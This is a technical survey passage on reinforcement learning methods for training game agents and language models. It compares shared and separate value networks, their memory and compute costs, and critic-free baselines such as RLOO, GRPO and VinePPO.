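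The value loss can dominate because of the scale of the rewards. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so if success earns 10 points instead of 1, the value gradient is about ten times as large at the start of training. Many implementations rescale advantages to a standard size, so the policy gradient does not grow with the rewards. Lowering $c$ can restore the balance, but it also slows value learning in the shared body.

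A shared body also makes it hard to train the two functions for different amounts of time. Cobbe and colleagues found that ordinary PPO did best with three passes over each batch. When they separated the losses, the policy nearly always needed only one pass. The value function benefited from more training, with gains tapering off at around six passes in the auxiliary phase. PPO's extra passes therefore seem to help mainly by training the value function.

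Even with balanced losses, predicting value can require details that a policy that generalizes should ignore. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, but one background is black and the other is blue. Moving right is the best action in both, but a trained PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. The reward of 10 comes only at the end, so with a discount of 0.999 per step, the opening positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

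The opening arrangement doesn't show how long a level is, so a network can correctly predict the values of both a short level and a long one only by memorizing something incidental, such as that a black background means a short level. If the policy uses the same features, it may also depend on backgrounds and do badly on levels it has not seen.

### Does separation help in games and robotics?

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of this question in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks and varying over 50 design choices. Within each group of related choices, they sampled settings at random and compared the 95th-percentile scores, so that each design could be judged on settings that suited it. Separate networks appeared to do better on four of the five tasks. Network size may be part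 of the reason. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, the best results came from a policy network with 16 to 32 units per layer and a value network with 256, a combination that is impossible when the two share their layers.

The robots in these tasks receive short lists of measurements, such as joint angles. But on Procgen, where agents learn from images, Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO did better with a shared network than with two separate ones. Raileanu and Fergus suggest that the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to train a network to interpret images, while the value loss provides more frequent and less noisy feedback.

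Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to keep this benefit without the interference. Over 100 million steps per game, it learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly all of Procgen's 16 games. They also tried PPG with a single network, blocking the value gradient in the policy phase and letting it through in the auxiliary phase. This did almost as well as the two-network version, so most of the gain came from restricting when the value loss could change the shared layers. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, as one would expect if each run disturbs the policy a little.

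Those experiments measured how fast agents learned. Raileanu and Fergus tested whether agents could play new levels after training on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps. Their method, DAAC, has a separate value network and trains the policy's body to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is a relative measure, so it should depend less than the value on how much of the level remains. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the body to produce features that don't reveal which of two observations from an episode came first. The scores below are averages over ten seeds, with PPO's score set to 100.

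| Method | What else trains the policy's body | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value, throughout | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Value, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | Advantage, plus hiding the order of events | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the levels it had trained on, but DAAC did better on new ones. The standard deviations are about 6 points, so IDAAC's small lead over DAAC could easily be chance. An ablation on four games kept the separate value network but had the policy's body predict value instead of advantage. This lowered scores on new levels, which supports the explanation about memorized details. Better value estimates alone therefore cannot account for DAAC's lead over PPO.

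Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that those with larger value errors generalized better. This is weaker evidence against sharing, because adding levels both makes values harder to memorize and gives the policy more varied training data. Value error and generalization would therefore rise together even if sharing did no harm.

### What each network learns when separate

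Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) studied the networks' internal representations in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of an assembly-line inspector who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The inspector only has to know whether the current part is defective, but predicting the inspector's future reward depends on how many parts are left. The smallest set of features that predicts value perfectly would therefore include the number of remaining parts but not whether the current one is defective, so a policy relying on those features alone couldn't inspect properly.

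To see whether real networks specialize like this, the researchers measured mutual information, which is how much one can learn about another quantity from the features. The table shows how PPO's features on Procgen changed when they replaced the shared body with separate ones for the policy and the value function.

| Information about | Policy's body | Value network's body |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
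| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The policy's body kept more information about actions and less about which level it was in, while the value network did the reverse. Garcin and colleagues link the first row to generalization by proving that the gap between average returns on training levels and on all levels is at most

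$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information that the policy's features carry about the level, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is a constant set by the range of possible returns. A 20% drop in that information lowers the bound by about 11%. The actual gap could be far below the bound, so the 11% figure does not predict how much generalization will improve.

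Using separate networks for the policy and value function adds weights, which could explain better scores without any specialization. Garcin and colleagues tested this by training networks of different sizes. PPO with separate networks still beat a shared network with four times as many weights.

This conflicts with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that plain PPO does better on Procgen with a shared network. They had tuned the loss weight and the number of passes for the shared version, which may have favored it and could explain the conflict. Whether two plain networks beat one on image-based games is still unsettled.

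The 37% increase in the policy's information about future reward is surprising, since the value loss no longer updated the policy's body. Garcin and colleagues traced it to the data. The policy's features captured about the same share of the available value information as before, but the observations now contained more of it. The value network affects the advantages used to train the policy, and the policy determines which situations come up. Giving the value network certain extra training objectives strengthened this effect and generally made the policy worse. Separating the networks therefore removes the direct conflict over weights, but they can still influence each other.

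Garcin and colleagues' experiments also help explain why PPG can benefit from training the policy's body on value, even though such training can cause overfitting. PPG's auxiliary phase pools data from many rounds of play. When they varied the amount of data, performance rose only when the value training used large, diverse batches. They conclude that diverse data favors features that predict value across levels over features that identify a particular level.

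The most direct evidence that conflicting gradients cause instability comes from Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on simulated robotics tasks with separate bodies, a fully shared body, and a shared body with the value gradient blocked. Performance collapsed with the fully shared body, and on HalfCheetah its gradients kept growing to extreme sizes. Blocking the value gradient prevented this and worked about as well as separate bodies.

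Each design had only three runs, but the contrast was large. The experiment used TD3, which reuses old data and trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated values. TD3's value network also learns by bootstrapping, which can itself be unstable, so a shared body might cause fewer problems under PPO.

### Why language models began with separate networks

An agent learning a video game usually starts with random weights and may need the value loss to learn useful features at all. A language model already has useful features from training on large amounts of text, so training it on the value loss can improve those features less and damage them more.

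In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their value network shared no weights with the policy, to prevent value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training." It was the same size as the policy and started as a copy of the reward model.

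Starting from the reward model gives the value network knowledge of what makes a good summary, though the reward model learned to score a summary only at its end. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces the project, shows that the copied network initially gives negative values for most tokens before the end, which training must correct. Even so, according to the paper, this starting point can greatly improve the first policy updates.

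Stiennon and colleagues compared separate policy and value networks with the shared network used in an earlier project, and the separate networks clearly obtained more reward. The result does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding interference, because separation also let them initialize the value network from the reward model. A cleaner test would have included a separate value network initialized with the same weights as the policy. The comparison also used the reward model's scores, not human judgments of the summaries. It is still good practical evidence for using two networks, although they need more memory.

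### Why some systems share the body again

By 2026, several groups were trying to keep a value function without adding a second large model. A cautious approach is to add a small value output to the policy and block its gradient from reaching the policy's body. *ADAPT* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that steers a robot through dark factories using sound and depth measurements. The value output also receives the fraction of the episode's time that remains. Raileanu and Fergus wanted to keep this kind of detail out of the policy's features, and here it reaches the value prediction without shaping the policy's body.

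*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to language models that carry out tasks over many turns. A lightweight value output reads the policy's features and estimates how much each action contributed to the final result. To train it, the system returns to two points in an episode, samples four short continuations from each, and uses their rewards as targets. Removing this per-action credit while keeping the same sampling budget lowered success by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points on three benchmarks. The policy's features therefore contained useful information about value even though the value loss had not shaped them. Because of the extra sampling, the full method needed 3.5 times as many environment interactions as the method it built on.

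The value output can be as small as a single linear layer with a few thousand trainable weights, as in a comparison method in *TRIAGE* (2026). The risk with such a small output is that the policy's body may discard information that the value prediction needs, and value training cannot recover it if the gradient is blocked from reaching the body.

Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, instead let the value loss train the whole language model. They reserve two vocabulary entries that the model never writes. Before each turn, the system reads the scores, or logits, that the model assigns to these entries as possible next tokens. The predicted reward is

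$$V_\theta(s_t) = R_{\max}\,\frac{z_{w^+}(s_t)-z_{w^-}(s_t)}{\tau_v}$$

where $z_{w^+}$ and $z_{w^-}$ are the two logits, $R_{\max}$ is the reward scale and $\tau_v$ is an adjustable constant. After the model has written its response, the system reads the same two logits again to predict the reward given that response. Only the earlier prediction enters the advantage, and the later one serves as extra practice at predicting value. Leaving out this practice lowered success on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based simulation, from 94.6% to 92.2% for the smallest model and from 96.1% to 91.2% for the middle one.

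Liang and colleagues compared SAPO with a version of PPO that used a separate value network. Both methods computed one advantage per turn. The table shows success rates averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Model size | PPO, separate networks | SAPO, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| ALFWorld | 14 billion | 97.9% | 98.7% |
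| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| WebShop | 14 billion | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, which suggests the methods perform about equally well. SAPO used 15% to 36% less peak memory and, on ALFWorld, took about 23% less time per training step.

The tie depended on controlling the size of the value loss. Success on these tasks earned a reward of 10, and SAPO divides the value targets by $R_{\max}$ before training. Without this step, ALFWorld success fell from 94.6% to 80.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 96.1% to 85.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. On chores requiring the model to move two objects, the smaller model's success fell from 87.7% to 45.2%.

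Liang and colleagues suspect that predicting large values requires large differences between logits, which disturbs what the model learned in pretraining. But larger targets also increase the value gradient, and the experiment did not lower the loss weight to compensate, so either effect could explain the drop. Either way, the shared network is sensitive to the scale of the value targets. Two separate networks would largely avoid this problem because a badly scaled value loss could not directly change the policy's weights.

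None of SAPO's four ablations blocked the value gradient, so the results do not show whether training the whole model on value was better than adding a small value output. An intermediate option is to freeze the pretrained body and train small sets of added weights, called adapters. Liang and colleagues cite Hydra-PPO, a 2023 method with one adapter for the policy and another for the value function. They also cite a variant with a single shared adapter, which again risks interference.

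SAPO's tests also cover only part of the damage that worried Stiennon and colleagues. A model could still do well on the household and shopping tasks while losing abilities that neither task uses. SAPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model offers some protection, but training applies it only to text from those two tasks.

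## What does a second network cost?

A separate value network avoids the conflicts that shared weights can cause, but developers have to fit it in memory and train it alongside the policy. If it is as large as the policy, it nearly doubles the memory the models take up. It usually adds much less to training time, because most of that time is spent generating answers, which doesn't involve the value network. A much smaller value network avoids most of the extra memory use, and experiments with Asymmetric PPO suggest that it can still work well.

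### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter policy

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a system for scheduling this kind of training across many GPUs, assumes the usual mixed-precision setup with the Adam optimizer. Each trained parameter then takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the totals in gigabytes are as follows.

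| Method | Policy | Value network | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 8-billion value network | 128 | 128 | 16 | 16 | 288 |
| PPO, 1-billion value network | 128 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 176 |
| No value network (such as GRPO) | 128 | – | 16 | 16 | 160 |
| DPO | 128 | – | – | 16 | 144 |

The table assumes that the reward and reference models also have 8 billion parameters and that everything stays in GPU memory. Splitting the models across more GPUs lowers the memory needed on each one but not the total.

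In the table, dropping the value network saves 44% of the memory, because a trained network takes eight times as much memory as a frozen one of the same size. Some accounts assume that all four models take equal memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, puts PPO's requirement at about four times that of one model, which implies a saving of a quarter. If a program scores the answers and there is no reference model, dropping the value network halves the total from 256 GB to 128 GB.

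These totals leave out the copy of the policy used for generation, the activations (intermediate results needed for the backward pass), and the cache that the policy builds up as it generates text. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 needs about 4.3 GB of cache for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, by the formula in the earlier performance analysis by Besta and colleagues. Thirty such sequences generated at once would take about as much memory as the 8-billion-parameter value network. Many newer models use a more compact cache, but it can still be a large part of peak memory, so removing the value network usually lowers measured memory by a smaller percentage than the table suggests.

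### Why removing the value network does not halve training time

*ReaL* (2024) lists six model calls in a PPO update. The policy generates answers, the reward model, reference model and value network each process them once, and then the policy and the value network train on them. Generating an answer takes roughly as much arithmetic as one forward pass over it. Besta and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on an answer, which requires both, takes about as much as three forward passes. The table counts the work for each answer in forward passes, assuming equal-sized models and one training pass over each batch.

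| Stage | PPO | No value network | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scoring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Training | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Removing the value network therefore cuts the arithmetic by 40%. It saves much less time, because generation is slow relative to the arithmetic it requires. The policy has to write tokens one at a time, and the GPU must reread the model's weights from memory for each one. Scoring and training can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel.

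*RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that generation took more than 68.4% of RLHF training time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 60% to 70%. Suppose an update takes 100 seconds, of which 68 go to generation. The other 32 seconds cover nine units of scoring and training, and the value network accounts for four of them, or about 14 seconds. Without it, the update takes 86 seconds. If all the scoring and training took no time, the update would still take 68 seconds.

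Removing the value network does not generally double training throughput, although claims like this are common. On its own, the removal would double throughput only if the value network took up half of the total time. The survey by Yang and colleagues reports that ReMax, an early critic-free method, "halves GPU memory usage and doubles training throughput" compared with PPO. Halving memory is plausible for the models themselves, but ReMax also generates an extra answer to each prompt to use as its baseline, which adds to the slowest stage. A larger speedup is possible if the freed memory allows bigger batches, or if PPO had been so short of memory that it kept moving data on and off the GPU.

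Measured time savings are also well below half. In *RPEG*, Besta and colleagues reduced time per update by 12% to 34% by merging the policy and value networks into one model with two outputs. Better scheduling can save as much time while keeping both networks. With separate policy and value networks of 8 or 70 billion parameters, their system ran 1.02 to 2.48 times as fast as verl, a widely used open library, with a median of 1.49.

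Generation takes a smaller share of the total time when answers are short or when the policy trains on each batch several times. Besta and colleagues also note that a system can start scoring finished answers while longer ones are still in progress. In these cases the value network accounts for a larger share, so removing it saves more time.

### The cost of doing without

A group baseline replaces the value network with extra answers. An update with room for 512 answers can cover 512 prompts with one answer each, or 64 prompts with eight answers each. The group average requires no extra answers if the developer already wanted eight per prompt. Otherwise, covering the same 512 prompts takes 4,096 answers. In the 100-second example, an update would then take up to seven times as long as a PPO update with one answer per prompt. The real figure should be lower, since GPUs generate more efficiently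 in large batches and need to process each prompt only once for the whole group.

Training on a group also has to wait for the group's slowest answer. Wang and colleagues examined a million real chatbot conversations and found that the median answer had 378 tokens, but 5% had more than 1,373. If lengths within a group were independent, a group of eight would have a 34% chance of including at least one answer that long, and a group of 32 an 81% chance. PPO has the same delay if it waits for the whole batch, but it can compute an advantage for each answer separately. With a value network, training can even begin on unfinished answers. Yang and colleagues describe a method, T-PPO, that does this and trains up to 2.5 times as fast.

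The wait wastes GPU capacity because GPUs do little work near the end of a batch. In one *RLHFSpec* measurement, a generation process with 24 unfinished answers produced 1,453 tokens per second, while another with one answer left produced 103. Moving five answers from the first to the second raised their combined output by 40%.

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a value network can save more training time than it adds by reducing the number of answers the policy must generate. Its value network takes only the prompt as input and predicts the chance that the policy will solve it. Training then needs just one answer per prompt, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, SPPO averaged 58.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO with eight answers per prompt. That difference is small, and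 the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs, but SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. Ordinary PPO also used one answer per prompt but reached only 56.4%, so generating fewer answers was not enough by itself.

DPO generates no text during training, and the reference model needs only one forward pass per answer. Since neither the reference model nor the preference pairs change, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities for the answers once, store them, and remove that model from memory. That would lower DPO's total in the memory table from 144 GB to 128 GB.

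However, someone has to generate and label DPO's preference pairs before training. This work is easy to overlook when the pairs come from a public dataset, and developers can spread it over many training runs by reusing the pairs. RLHF with a learned reward model also needs labeled pairs, so what DPO avoids by comparison is generating and scoring responses during training. Reinforcement learning needs no preference labels for mathematics problems that a program can mark.

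### Asymmetric PPO

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested whether the value network has to be as large as the policy. They first paired policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with a value network of only 0.6 billion. All three policies improved on their starting scores, but by less than with a value network of their own size.

Adding a second small value network and averaging the two predictions barely helped. If each network's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the average has error variance

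$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Averaging two networks' predictions halves the variance if their errors are independent but doesn't reduce it if their errors are identical. In game-playing agents, value networks start from different random weights, so they tend to make different errors. Here both networks started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same answers, so their predictions were almost the same.

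Liu and colleagues made the two value networks differ by splitting the training data. The policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, and each value network trains on a different half of them. Both networks therefore train on every prompt, whereas a random split could leave one untrained on some prompts. The researchers then use the average of the two networks' predictions to compute advantages in the usual way.

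The method, AsyPPO, also uses disagreement between the networks to change the policy's training. It ignores the advantages for the 20% of tokens where the networks agree most, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. It also gives the policy an entropy bonus for keeping several next tokens likely, except on the 20% of tokens where the networks disagree most. Those tokens are often adverbs and interjections, where exploring alternatives seems unlikely to improve the reasoning.

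AsyPPO reduced peak memory by about 20% compared with standard PPO, to around the same level as GRPO. It also shortened each training step by about 20 seconds, or about 2.5% of a step lasting around 800 seconds. That fits the earlier estimate that the value network has a small effect on time when answers are long. But step time may understate the hardware a value network needs. The runs with a 14-billion-parameter policy put the policy on 16 GPUs and the value networks on another 16, so the two groups could do some of their work at the same time. A method without a value network could have used the second 16 GPUs for something else.

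The table shows average accuracy in percent on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Policy | Task | Before training | PPO | AsyPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Mathematics | 41.4 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mathematics | 4.6 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | Code | 45.6 | 49.7 | 55.2 |

AsyPPO beat GRPO by about 3 points on average across four mathematics benchmarks, using a 14-billion-parameter policy and two 4-billion-parameter value networks. In a separate comparison with a policy of the same size, AsyPPO scored 61.3% with two 1.7-billion-parameter value networks, while VAPO, a version of PPO designed for long reasoning, scored 54.8%.

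The value network does seem to need a minimum size. A single 1.7-billion-parameter value network could train the 8-billion-parameter policy but not the 14-billion-parameter one, which needed either one 4-billion-parameter value network or two 1.7-billion-parameter ones. Four or eight networks brought little further benefit. But larger value networks steadily improved the 8-billion-parameter policy's best score, so small ones save memory but lose some accuracy.

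AsyPPO's lead over PPO therefore does not show that small value networks are better, because much of it may come from the other changes to training. In one test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, ignoring the advantages where the networks agreed added about 6 points on its own. A fairer test of size would apply the same changes to PPO with a large value network. The published settings also list only one random seed, and Liu and colleagues say they plan to test more. The results are still fairly convincing evidence that a value network can be much smaller than the policy, especially since SPPO had similar results. Its 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter value network and 58.1% with one as large as the policy.

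The smaller network reduced the memory needed for the trained models by 39% under the 16-byte count, but it reduced SPPO's peak memory by only 12.8%. Some of the gap comes from the training script, which let the generation software use up to 80% of each GPU's memory and moved the policy's weights and optimizer data off the GPU when they were not in use.

AsyPPO still samples 32 answers per prompt and needs several of them to split between its value networks, so it does not reduce generation. It adds value networks to group sampling with little overhead, whereas SPPO replaces group sampling with a value network.

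### Engineering costs

A value network also has to be configured and debugged. In the AsyPPO and SPPO experiments, it had its own learning rate, five to ten times the policy's. AsyPPO's value networks also had their own batch size, warm-up and weight decay, and the method adds two settings for the shares of tokens to leave out. Good settings do not always transfer between policy sizes. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, withholding the entropy bonus from 40% of tokens kept training stable, but with an 8-billion-parameter policy, withholding it from more than 20% made the policy's choices collapse onto a few tokens.

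Failed runs can be a bigger burden than the extra memory. When Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO for the SPPO comparison, its average score fell from 45.0% to 44.1%, and they stopped the run early because performance was collapsing. A developer then has to work out whether the value network, the policy's settings or the reward caused the failure, whereas critic-free training has no value network to check.

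Software support is less of an obstacle. OpenRLHF, another open library, supports both PPO and GRPO, and both ran in verl in the SPPO experiments. Liu and colleagues built AsyPPO in ROLL, whose standard workflow already includes a value network. Less common designs, such as two value networks trained on different answers, still require custom code.

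## How can a policy learn from rewards without a value network?

A policy can learn without a value network by comparing the reward for each answer with the rewards for other answers. Methods differ mainly in which answers they compare and how they scale the difference. Most give every token in an answer the same credit. This works well for language models, though it seems crude for answers thousands of tokens long, and researchers disagree about why it works.

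### From the batch mean to GRPO

The simplest version is REINFORCE with a batch mean. Training collects $B$ answers, usually to different prompts, and subtracts their average reward from each one:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R_j$$

This needs only one answer per prompt, but it doesn't account for differences in difficulty between prompts. In the earlier example of three prompts with success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, its mean squared multiplier is 0.25, compared with 0.143 when using the true success rates.

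REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to training on human preferences, samples $K$ answers to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Because $b_i$ leaves out the answer's own reward, it is independent of that answer and adds no bias. It is still a rough estimate, with an error variance of $p(1-p)/(K-1)$ for a prompt with success rate $p$. In the example, this averages $0.143/(K-1)$, which adds to the variance of 0.143 that no baseline of this type can remove.

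| Baseline | Mean squared multiplier | Groups in which all rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 0.250 | – |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 0.287 | 71% |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 0.191 | 48% |
| RLOO, 8 answers | 0.164 | 29% |
| RLOO, 16 answers | 0.153 | 12% |

With two answers per prompt, the baseline for each is the other's reward, either 0 or 1, which is worse than using the same average for all prompts. With eight answers, the baseline works about as well as the value network whose error variance is 0.02. Going from eight to 16 doubles the number of answers to generate but reduces the noise per answer by only 7%.

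GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar R$, including the answer's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

The subtraction is the same as RLOO's apart from its scale, because the group average is made up of $R_i$ and $K-1$ times the average of the others:

$$R_i - \bar R = R_i - \frac{R_i + (K-1)\,b_i}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

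If three of eight answers are right, RLOO gives each right answer an advantage of 0.714 and each wrong one −0.429. Subtracting the group average instead gives 0.625 and −0.375, which are 7/8 as large. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

GRPO puts its advantages into PPO's clipped objective, averaging over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right]$$

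Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio from PPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by $|y_i|$ and by the standard deviation. Its advantages equal RLOO's up to a scale factor. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO-style training differs from RLOO in practice mainly in how it applies the reference-model penalty and whether it uses PPO's clipping.

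### Side effects of GRPO's normalization

When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. Dividing by it multiplies a prompt's weight by 2 when the success rate is 50% and by 3.3 when it is 90% or 10%. With large groups, training in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces to earlier work. Raising a prompt's success rate from 89% to 99% then counts more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. The division gives prompts the model has almost mastered the same boost as hard prompts, even though a developer might want to favor the hard ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

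Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a wrong answer across its tokens. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token, and the policy can drift toward them. Among right answers, dividing by length favors short ones.

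Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward leveled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy. The length division may also have caused some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during GRPO training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open PPO implementations they checked, so the problem can also occur in training with a critic.

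Neither normalization helps when every answer in a group gets the same reward. All the advantages are then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the answers. In the example, this happens to 29% of all groups of eight and to 43% of the groups for the easy and hard prompts. DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, replaces such groups with new ones.

Discarding these groups makes the baselines in the remaining ones inaccurate, a bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes. For the prompt with a 10% success rate, the remaining groups of eight have an average success rate of 17.6%. The bias is less serious than this suggests, because without division by the standard deviation, the discarded groups would have contributed exactly zero to the update. Leaving them out therefore changes the update's size but not its average direction.

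### Recovering credit for individual tokens

RLOO and GRPO reinforce a false start as much as its later correction. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, address this by sampling more text. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy writes $K$ fresh continuations, and their average reward estimates the value of that point. The advantage of a step is the change in this estimate from its beginning to its end:

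$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$th continuation. If five of nine continuations sampled before the model writes "17.05 − 14.40" succeed, and one of nine sampled afterward succeeds, every token in that step gets an advantage of −0.44. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

VinePPO's estimates are noisy, but they are unbiased for any number of sampled continuations $K$, unlike those of an inaccurate value network. This assumes that continuing from the pasted text of a partial answer is equivalent to continuing the original answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that feeding the text back in does not always reproduce the model's original internal state.

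The drawback is that VinePPO has to generate much more text. With nine continuations per step, an answer with ten equal steps needs 90 continuations, which together are about as long as 50 full answers. Longer answers have both more steps and longer continuations, so the amount of generated text grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. On the fairly short solutions in their mathematics tests, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that each update took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and three times as fast with the smaller one, because it needed far fewer updates. In tests with one, three and nine continuations per step, more continuations gave higher accuracy and faster training overall.

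Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, weight the tokens differently without sampling more text. They rewrite generalized advantage estimation so that the error at each token also updates the tokens before it, by amounts that shrink with distance:

$$\hat g = \sum_t \delta_t\, e_t, \qquad e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is a running total of the gradients so far, with less weight on older ones. In PPO, $\delta_t$ comes from the value network and shows where an answer went wrong. GRPO-λ has no value network, so it uses the answer's GRPO advantage for every $\delta_t$. The weights therefore depend only on a token's position and the length of the answer, and they cannot single out the line that treats clock times as decimals.

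GRPO-λ beat GRPO, raising average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.9% to 45.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14.2% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one. But weighting patterns that emphasized different parts of the answer also beat GRPO, so the gain probably doesn't come from finding the decisive tokens. The method also limits negative advantages to −0.1, which could account for some of the improvement. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that it made training less stable and moved the policy further from the reference model.

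The optimal token baseline, which weights rewards by squared gradient size, can also vary from token to token without a value network. It is meant to reduce noise in the update, but it does not estimate whether a particular step made success more likely.

### FlashREINFORCE: one answer per prompt

SPPO showed that a value network can replace group sampling, allowing training on one answer per prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, managed this without a value network, by returning to the batch mean. Their system is asynchronous, meaning that some GPUs generate answers continuously while others train the policy. No answer has to wait for the rest of its group, but by the time training uses an answer, the policy may have changed several times. The objective is

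$$J = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{m_i A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu_i(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

where $A_i$ is the reward minus the batch mean and $\mu_i$ is the older policy that wrote the answer. The ratio corrects for changes in the probability of each token, but not for the fact that the older policy also wrote all the text before it. FlashREINFORCE therefore measures how far the token probabilities have moved on average over the answer, and sets $m_i$ to 0 if they have moved too far. This discards the whole answer. When Hu and colleagues discarded individual tokens instead, training collapsed within 1,237 updates, while the original version remained stable through 2,160.

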